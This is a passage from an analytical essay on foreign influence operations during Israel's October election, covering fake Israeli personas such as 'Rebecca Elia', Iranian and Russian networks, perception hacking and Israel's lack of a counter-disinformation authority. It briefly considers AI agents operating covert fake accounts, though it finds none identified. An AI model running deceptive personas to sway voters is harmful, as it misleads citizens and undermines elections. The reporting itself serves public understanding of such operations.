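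Guessing at undetected agents could itself help an influence operation. Lindsay counts "perception hacking" as a form of influence, in which operators spread doubts about an election, sometimes by promoting false claims of interference. Even an operator whose agents had failed completely could benefit if Americans believed that agents were everywhere.

### Israel's election

IntelEye's thousand accounts commented on the campaign before Israel voted on 27 October, but the company itself said they had little success. Much more evidence exists about foreign fake accounts, some of which had a real audience.

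One account was in the name of Rebecca Elia, supposedly a 34-year-old from Tel Aviv who loved football and hated Netanyahu. Feuer (2026), in *Fake Israelis, real danger*, found that he and Elia had 45 Facebook friends in common, including journalists and academics. Her posts drew hundreds of likes and shares and many enthusiastic comments, far more than most of the 2022 tweets received. Elia had a place among people who know one another, which Marcy Dolan would also need.

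According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel struggles to counter AI-powered foreign disinformation campaigns*, nearly one in five identified campaigns planted material that Israeli media then reported as genuine. The share is probably lower among all campaigns, because those that reach the news are easier to identify. Mainstream coverage puts an operation in Category Four of Nimmo's Breakout Scale, higher than any of the five operations in OpenAI's first report.

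Several groups were looking for foreign accounts as the vote approached:

- The public broadcaster Kan reported that foreign-linked bot networks active around the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 had returned to influence political debate, according to Israel National News' *Political interference* (2026).
- A report covered by the Israeli news site mako mapped efforts by Iran, by the Russian operation Doppelganger and by Isnad, a network associated with the Muslim Brotherhood.
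- Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, announced that a foreign campaign was trying to sow division, and removed fake accounts. Rad (2026), in *Iran-Linked Accounts Pose as Israelis Before Vote, Researchers Say*, reported that researchers thought the riskiest period might come after the polls closed.

Israel still had no national policy on foreign influence operations and no authority responsible for stopping them, according to a state comptroller's report that summer. Shin Bet can investigate, but The Jerusalem Post says small watchdog groups are doing work that should be done by a permanent national institution.

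None of these accounts of the election appears to identify AI agents as the operators of the foreign networks, though journalists and watchdogs would probably have needed help from a platform or an intelligence agency to do so.

It is also hard to say what Iran would have counted as success. Most of the foreign networks in a study that Feuer describes attacked the right-wing government. On election day, however, a network of fake Iranian accounts urged Israelis to support Netanyahu, according to a Haaretz investigation relayed by the Persian-language broadcaster Radio Farda. Iran may have wanted to deepen divisions among Israelis whoever won, in which case the vote count would not show whether it had succeeded. Alternatively, different teams may have had different instructions.
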